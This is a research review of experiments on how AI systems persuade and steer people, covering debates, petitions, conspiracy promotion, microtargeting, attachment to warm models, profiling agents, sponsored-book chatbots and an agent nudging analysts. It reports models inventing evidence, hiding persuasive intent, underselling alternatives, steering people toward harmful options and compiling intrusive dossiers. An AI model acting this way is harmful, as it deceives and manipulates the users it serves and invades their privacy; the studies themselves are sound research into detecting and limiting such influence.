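The coaching tool let the debaters question the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with about 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. By the researchers' main estimates, no individual was more persuasive than the AI. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

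The researchers then made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restrictions, its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

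### Why volume is the favoured explanation

The effect of restricting the AI's length and speed suggests that it was more persuasive because it could write more, not because it had special insight into people. Three other findings support this. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

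This is good evidence, but the number of claims doesn't fully explain the results. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet the restricted AI made about 12 and did no better. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or expressed them better. The restriction may also have hurt the AI in other ways, since it changed length, speed and content together.

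It's also unclear why making more claims should be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take its length as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The answer matters for defences, because people could learn to distrust the length of a list but have reason to listen to an argument that is relevant to them.

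Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the other person felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). This isn't surprising, since checking 37 claims in 15 minutes is hardly practical. The accuracy of a persuasive AI therefore depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

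### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, which tested whether AI could get people to act on a cause rather than just agree with it. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

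The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who had a neutral chat. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more of a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the conversations changed people's opinions and how much they increased signing. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

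So the amount of information may explain changes of opinion but not action. One reason is that opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it and only needed prompting. A campaign may therefore need one chatbot to get its supporters to act and another to convert opponents.

The correlations themselves are less conclusive. They rest on 15 and 8 data points, and the effects of the eight strategies on signing differed by at most 7.5 points. With so little variation, random error could hide a moderate relationship.

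In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could change what people did. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

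That is a threefold advantage, but it involved very small sums that participants had only just received. It can't show whether an AI could persuade someone to set up a monthly direct debit. The canvassers were also typing to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text, although their experience came from real-world fundraising. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

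### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people of things that are false. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. The experiments had no control chat because earlier ones had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

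In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It complied with 97 percent of requests to promote a conspiracy theory.

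One participant described a theory that the government uses aircraft trails, or "chemtrails", to control people's behaviour, and gave it a 49 percent chance of being true. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant raised that estimate to 99 percent. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the participant lowered it to 10 percent.

That case is extreme, but the correction worked on average too. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points more sceptical than when they started. These participants learned straight away that the AI had misled them, and another AI then answered its specific claims. Corrections may be harder to deliver outside a laboratory, where someone deceived by a private chatbot may never find out.

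Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments prevented much of the rise in belief, cutting it to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to argue for the theory at all in about 15 percent of conversations. In some of these, it began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

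When the model complied, it still had 64 percent of its earlier effect. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, much as the mattress assistant left out a cheaper rival. The instruction also helps only if the operator chooses to include it, which a propagandist would not do.

Developers can build some of the same protection into their models. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four then-leading models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three companies could presumably have trained their models to do the same.

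Participants in that experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory produced much smaller increases, none of them clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation, than about what they privately believe. Participants didn't publish their posts, so these results are evidence only about their intentions.

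### What the design cannot show

The biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary life is that researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to get people to open the chat and keep reading, and most voters have little interest in discussing tax policy with a chatbot. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred does so, average opinion among all voters moves by a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reaching people may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right persuasion technique.

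The researchers also choose the topic, and the AI argues unopposed. In ordinary use, an AI trying to persuade someone covertly has to wait for a suitable moment or create one. When Velez and colleagues had an assistant do this over eight weeks, it barely changed opinions.

Participants might also say they changed their minds just to please the researchers. This probably isn't the main explanation, because people signed real petitions in their own names and some of the changes in opinion lasted. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues found 36 to 42 percent remaining after a similar interval. But the effect was much smaller when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with human experts again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the people who replied, the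 AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over humans had fallen to 1.5.

These figures measure the effect that remains after one conversation, or at most a few on separate issues. They don't show what happens when an AI returns to the same subject every week. The effects might build up, or people might get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, while a friend or family doctor starts with trust. An assistant that someone has relied on for months might have a similar advantage, but none of these participants had that history with the model that argued with them.

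## Experiments on tailoring the message and building a relationship

An assistant that someone has used for months may have earned their trust, and it can also tailor its arguments to them. Researchers call this tailoring personalisation, or microtargeting when a political campaign does it. It usually adds little to an argument that is already good, although a few experiments found sizeable gains. Experiments also show that friendly chatbots create some attachment within weeks, but nobody in those experiments used the chatbots to sell or argue for anything.

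### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two messages about a carbon tax. The first moves younger voters by 6 points and older voters by 2, while the second moves younger voters by 3 and older voters by 5. If the two groups are the same size, sending either message to everyone moves opinion by 4 points on average, and sending each group its better message moves opinion by 5.5. If the first message worked best on both groups, tailoring by age would not help.

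Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that the second situation is more common, because political messages tend to sway different groups in broadly similar ways. They also describe the most extensive earlier test, by Tappin and colleagues (2023). In that test, targeting by demographic and political traits clearly beat untargeted messages, but only on some issues. That kind of targeting chooses among messages that researchers have already tried on people, whereas a language model given a profile in its prompt must predict what will work.

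### Matching a message to a personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements for different personalities, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. They asked 120 people to compare the paired advertisements and fill in a personality questionnaire. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion had, on average, a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the extravert's advertisement. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but the researchers detected no effect for agreeableness.

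The same three effects were smaller, between 0.16 and 0.29, when the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people. They told some participants beforehand that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also tailored them to particular personalities. Neither disclosure made a detectable difference.

Preferring one advertisement to another is weak evidence of persuasion, because an extravert can enjoy the livelier advertisement for a phone without wanting the phone any more. Later studies in the series used other measures, including how much people would pay, and personalised messages still did better than unpersonalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found a small advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality.

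### Demographics in a prompt

Hackenburg and Margetts directly measured how much messages changed people's opinions. They gave GPT-4 facts about each participant in one group, such as age, gender and party, and had it write a tailored 200-word message on one of four issues. A second group read messages tailored to the wrong traits, and a third read an untailored message. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved people, compared with a control group.

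| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Tailored messages clearly did worse than the untailored message on China and NATO, but the average difference across the four issues could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly help either, with an effect of 0.13 points for each additional trait.

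Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may get a group's average opinion right but write as if every member held it, which could come across as a stereotype. The second and third explanations leave more room for improvement, because a better model might make fewer of these mistakes.

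The column for the wrong traits matters because a real operator's information is often out of date or mistaken. Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved people about 3 points less, on average, than untailored ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Wrongly personalised appeals consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals raised more in one study but not in the other. If correct tailoring added 2 points and wrong tailoring subtracted 3, an operator would have to be right about more than 60 percent of people to do better than sending everyone the untailored message.

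The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models either demographic data or the person's initial opinion on the issue. The researchers tried putting this information in the prompt, training the model on personalised examples, and predicting which reply would persuade that person most. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for customised messages.

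### The debates that favoured personalisation

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

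With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents who lacked it. The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher, with a confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. The study's best-known figure, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, is the same result expressed as a probability. Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a 64.4 percent chance, excluding cases in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

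GPT-4 without the personal data did not clearly beat the humans, and the humans did not clearly benefit from having the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. GPT-4 did better with the data, but the difference only just passed the usual test for ruling out chance (a p-value of 0.04, where the threshold is 0.05), with about 150 people in each group.

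The debate format also makes the effect harder to interpret. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to end up more convinced of the side they had been arguing. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage over the other opponents may therefore be that it stopped people from convincing themselves of their assigned position. Most people who chat with an assistant aren't defending an assigned position.

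The estimated effect was still a 64 percent increase in the odds on the ten topics where people held the strongest opinions, but it was no longer statistically significant. There were so few debates on those topics that the true effect could have been anything from a small decrease to a threefold increase, so the result doesn't show that strong opinions protect people.

### Why the studies disagree

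The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring messages because they used simple demographics instead of rich psychological profiles. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their result doesn't rule out gains from better data. They respond that traits such as party and race strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have this information but rarely have a voter's answers to a personality test.

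The quality of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the debates produced one of the largest effects with just six demographic facts. Message length may also be part of the explanation. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by making many claims, as the models in the larger political experiments seem to have done. When there is room for only a few arguments, choosing the right one probably matters more. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would be easy to vary message length and personal data in the same experiment.

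Chance is probably also part of the explanation. If personalisation adds a point or two, small experiments will sometimes find no effect and sometimes a large one, and the large effects attract more attention. The largest study gives the best estimate of the average, so the most credible figure for political conversations personalised with demographic data is less than half a point. That study is weaker evidence about shopping or personal advice, where an individual's circumstances matter more.

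The studies also measured different outcomes. In the charity chatbot experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), emotional language and a chatbot's apparent personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Readers can therefore rate a personalised message highly without being more likely to do what the operator wants.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked a set of options with help from an AI that argued for its own ranking. When the AI related its advice to the person's context, people reconsidered more often and moved closer to its ranking, even though it offered no new evidence. Their ratings of the AI didn't detectably change, but they reported feeling more influenced. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that context might work because people are more likely to engage with something that feels close to their own lives. For example, a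 mattress buyer with a new baby has an obvious reason to care about undisturbed sleep, and an assistant can use that without knowing the buyer's personality type.

### What an AI can find out

In most of these experiments, participants filled in a survey and the researchers passed the answers to the model. An agent could gather much more, partly by inferring things the user never said. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) includes inference in its list of abilities. The institute tested it with a guessing game, in which 35 models took part in 5,060 conversations and tried to infer a fact that the other player might be hiding. People asking for advice have less reason to be careful than players in a guessing game, because they want the assistant to understand their situation, and they will often volunteer such facts.

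Agents can also gather information about a person from outside the conversation. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*). On intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work each represented was 30 hours.

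The agent inferred some of its findings instead of finding them through search. It worked out one home address from an email domain that combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. It occasionally uncovered evidence of affairs and hidden relatives, and one volunteer confirmed an infidelity that they had thought was well hidden.

This removes a practical obstacle to the rich profiles that Teeny and Matz consider necessary. It doesn't show that the profiles would make an agent more persuasive, because the researchers didn't try to persuade anyone. An agent that knows about an affair could also coerce someone by threatening to reveal it, which wouldn't require a good argument.

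### Four weeks with a friendly model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied the other possible advantage of long use, a relationship with the user. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with the model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions that differed in warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed an interest in the user. The coldest was formal and avoided anything personal.

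At first, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Averaged over the month, users of the warmer versions scored 6 points higher on sadness and 10 points higher on feeling understood. They also placed the model about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend.

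The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the warmest one put people off. By the researchers' scoring, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level of warmth. Using a warm model for four weeks produced no detectable improvement in loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high as in a group who had talked with a model only once, a month earlier. People were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the month of contact may not be the only cause of the difference. People using the warmer versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people using the colder ones.

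The researchers also found that 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they compare to dependency. Ordinary fluctuations in ratings would put some people in this category, so the comparison between versions is better evidence than that figure alone. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one, or about one extra case for every 23 people. The difference was larger, one extra case for every 11 people, between those who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and those who discussed political topics with a cold one.

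These changes in a general population are modest, and they don't measure persuasion. The closest result is that the warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points. Reliance includes following the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Greater reliance might make it easier for an operator to steer someone, but the model in this experiment had nothing to promote.

### Memory and closeness

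Kirk and colleagues also gave half of the participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but had no detectable effect on how engaging or helpful participants found it, or on their wellbeing. Warmth could substitute for memory in making the model seem personalised, because participants without the memory feature still rated the warmer versions as 13 points more personalised.

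Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Tailored to you*. In their study, 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had access to the previous days' conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the model each day, and found it more competent and useful. These changes were about the same in all three groups, so repeated contact seems to have been enough to produce them.

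Personalisation may have made people more wary at first. After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking less of the model's advice than the group without personalisation. The researchers suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon can feel presumptuous. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so in that group the difference must have come from the model's instructions to personalise. The gap narrowed over the following days.

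Two other results are more relevant to steering, although both come from exploratory analyses of a study with many outcomes. In a final task, people with the memory version accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If this finding holds up, memory could help an agent collect the information it needs without users feeling that they have revealed more than usual.

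### What months of memory could add

The personalised models in these experiments had only a profile of the person or a few weeks of conversation to draw on, and Akbulut and colleagues told theirs not to speculate beyond what people had said. An agent with months of memory could look for patterns, such as when someone is tired, what they regret buying and whose opinion they quote, and then wait for a useful moment. For example, the mattress assistant might not mention mattresses until the user complains of a bad night in the week they get paid.

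Such an agent could also record how the person responded to earlier attempts, but learning from those responses would be slow. Suppose flattery moves a particular person 3 points more than statistics do, while the person's answers vary by about 15 points from one occasion to the next for unrelated reasons. The agent would need about 200 attempts with each approach to distinguish the difference clearly from chance, which would take more than a year at one attempt a day. Pooling data from thousands of similar users would be much faster, but the operator would then be back to choosing among tested messages. The agent could use a single helpful fact, such as that the person has a new baby, without any of this learning.

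The advantage an AI gains from trust is the least tested. Kirk and colleagues showed that a model's manner can create attachment, and the political experiments showed that an AI can persuade strangers, but neither studied attachment and persuasion together. The basic-income study came closest and found almost no effect, but its assistant was arguing about a public policy. A more revealing experiment would let people use an ordinary assistant for several months, then give them a recommendation for a sponsored product. Half would get it from the assistant they knew, and half from an identical model with no shared history.

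## Experiments on whether people notice they are being steered

When an AI steers people towards a product or a decision, most of them don't report it, even when researchers ask directly. Some of those who do notice the steering go along with it anyway. But most of these findings depend on what people say about their own decisions, and someone who doesn't mention an influence may have missed it, forgotten it or thought it unimportant.

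### The bookshop experiment

In the most informative test, a bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Software secretly picked a random fifth of the books people saw to be the sponsored ones. The sponsored books should therefore have been as good as the rest on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

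One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. Another used a neutral chatbot, which also showed sponsored books first but gave every book its original catalogue description. The remaining groups used chatbots told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In another, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

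| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

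Chatting by itself made little difference, and the gap between the neutral chatbot and the search page could easily be due to chance. The instruction to persuade accounted for nearly all of the effect. It worked about equally well with all five models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3), so a company that wanted to steer people this way probably wouldn't need a special model.

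The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as favoured. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. A low average could therefore mean that people noticed no bias, or that they noticed some but named the wrong books.

Most of the low scores came from people who reported no bias. Only 14.6 percent of people who used the chatbot that hid its intent reported bias, compared with 22.3 percent for the openly persuasive one, but 68.0 percent of the products that the first group named were sponsored. Among people who reported bias on the search page, the figure was 24.4 percent, little better than guessing.

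Some people will report bias whatever the assistant does. The published scores imply that about 10 percent of people using the neutral chatbot did so, because a score of 3.6 percent divided by an accuracy of 37.6 percent is 9.6 percent. A standard correction subtracts this background rate and divides by the share of people who would not report bias regardless. It gives (22.3 − 9.6) / (100 − 9.6), or about 14 percent who noticed the persuasive chatbot's steering. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the figure is between 5 and 6 percent. Both figures may be slightly too low, because the neutral chatbot did put sponsored books first, and some of the people who reported bias may have noticed that.

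Hiding the persuasion made it less effective for the sponsor. Per 100 people, the persuasive chatbot produced about 34 more sponsored choices and about 13 more reports of bias than the neutral one, while the covert chatbot produced 14 more choices and 5 more reports. Both produced a little under three extra choices per extra report, so the models seem to have hidden their persuasion mainly by doing less of it. These ratios are rough, and they come from a simple written instruction. An operator with data on which conversations drew complaints might be able to get more sponsored choices per report.

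### Underselling the other books

To find out how the chatbots steered people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics and had three language models check every book description for them. They counted a tactic as present only when all three models agreed, and compared how often each tactic appeared for sponsored books and for the other books in the same conversation.

The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language almost every time, 96 percentage points more often than it did unsponsored ones. It was also 65 points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's tastes. It was 55 points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly and give no reason to read it. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

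Caveats about the unsponsored books were the best predictor of whether a user chose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions. When the chatbot attached caveats to all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones, users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated the two groups alike. Personalisation was the only form of promotion that clearly predicted a sponsored choice.

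Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the ranking suggests. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so there were few conversations without praise for comparison, and praise could matter a great deal without showing up in the analysis. The chatbots also chose their tactics during the conversation, so a reader already leaning towards the sponsored book might have given them more chances to dismiss the others.

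If underselling does matter this much, it would help explain the low detection scores. A shopper wary of a hard sell would examine the glowing paragraph about the sponsored novel, but may be influenced more by the half-line about the book next to it, which just makes that book seem dull. Demonstrably false claims in favour of sponsored books, which a fact-checker could catch, were rare. Claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue, such as vague references to critical acclaim, were much more common.

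The instruction to hide the persuasion cut the difference in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, but the difference in caveats only from 55 points to 38. Together, the tactics and language features the researchers measured accounted for over 90 percent of the gap in sponsored choices between the persuasive chatbot and the covert one.

### The label and the debriefing

Labels are the standard remedy for hidden advertising, but in this experiment the label and the warning didn't clearly reduce sponsored choices. The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with them, with a confidence interval from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. Even a drop of 15 points would have left sponsored choices about 19 points above the neutral chatbot's level. The two chatbots were also tested in different rounds of the study, the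 one without labels in January 2026 and the labelled one in February.

The labelled group scored only 35.1 percent on detection, even though they had read a warning and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was talking. Another possibility is that people didn't think of promotion as "bias" when the shop had told them about it, in which case the score understates what they knew. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which probably made the bias harder to recognize.

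After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment, and offered the same choice again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

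Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction, because most people stood by their books even after learning about the persuasion. Another explanation is that people didn't care very much which book they got, since the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and most people preferred a dollar. That would make them easy to steer and leave them with little to regret. The researchers had also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, a check that a careful shopper might make before paying.

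Although the group with labels already knew about the sponsorship, they changed their minds after the debriefing about as often as the groups without labels. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which probably put some people off a book they would otherwise have been happy to read.

### When the advice is harmful

Choosing a sponsored novel usually does a reader no harm, so the bookshop experiment can't show whether people would notice advice that was bad for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people, using imaginary dilemmas about money or personal conflict. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying products that were excessive or created dependence, and responding to conflict by withdrawing or blaming oneself.

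People rated the options in a dilemma, discussed it with an AI agent, and then rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective of steering people towards a harmful option. A third agent had the same kind of objective and also a set of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

In the financial dilemmas, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3 percent with the neutral one. (The abstract has 62.3 and 35.8 percent for the same comparison.) In the personal dilemmas, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. Adding the psychological tactics made no detectable difference to these rates.

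Most people still rated the agents as helpful. In the financial dilemmas, 86.8 percent rated the manipulative agent as helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral agent. In the personal dilemmas, the ratings were nearly the same, at 86.4 and 87.1 percent. The agent with the tactics relied heavily on pleasant ones, such as making the person feel good about an option, and seldom used guilt.

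Sabour and colleagues infer from these ratings that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, but people can find an agent helpful and still know that it is steering them. The comments people wrote without being asked about hidden motives are a better clue. In the financial dilemmas, none of those who had used the neutral agent mentioned signs of manipulation, compared with 13.2 percent for the manipulative agent and 28.9 percent for the one with tactics. Each group had only about 40 people, so the last two figures represent about 5 and 11 people.

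If that difference is real, the psychological tactics made the agent's influence easier to notice without making it more effective. A manipulator would then do better to give a capable model a goal and leave them out. In the personal dilemmas, where people may be less inclined to look for a sales pitch, fewer than 10 percent of participants mentioned any influence with either manipulative agent, and the difference from the neutral agent could be due to chance.

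The dilemmas were imaginary, so nobody lost money or damaged a friendship. People might have been more careful with their own savings, or less careful with an assistant they had used for months.

### Influence through help with a task

In a shop, people at least know that someone may be trying to sell them something. They have less reason to be on guard when an AI is helping them write an email or analyse data.

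Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2023. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on GPT-3 and set to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions had moved the same way when they answered a survey afterwards. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced.

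More recently, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The assistant's suggestions also changed attitudes more than similar arguments presented as a fixed block of text. One explanation is that people who accept and complete a half-finished sentence come to think of the argument as their own, though the experiments don't settle this.

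*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested professionals on their own subject. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on a realistic task, evaluating a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme for its members. They had to estimate what the programme achieved and recommend whether to expand it or end it.

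The participants had to make four decisions on which competent analysts could disagree. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and count every farm equally or give more weight to the big ones. For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported a different option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

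On the four analytical decisions, the agent favored an option picked by coin flip. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the agent had no influence. Even when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume the expert still makes the important decisions when an agent does the work, but most of the decisions in this experiment followed the agent's randomly chosen option.

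The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent could also steer the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured on those decisions, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of 50 people, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. For example, a programme that raises both harvests and costs will look good if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but may not if they measure yield per dollar, so the choice of measure largely decides the recommendation in advance.

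KIberblick reports that on 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

Afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random. Wright concludes that the analysts were passing off Claude's reasoning as their own, apparently without realizing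 it.

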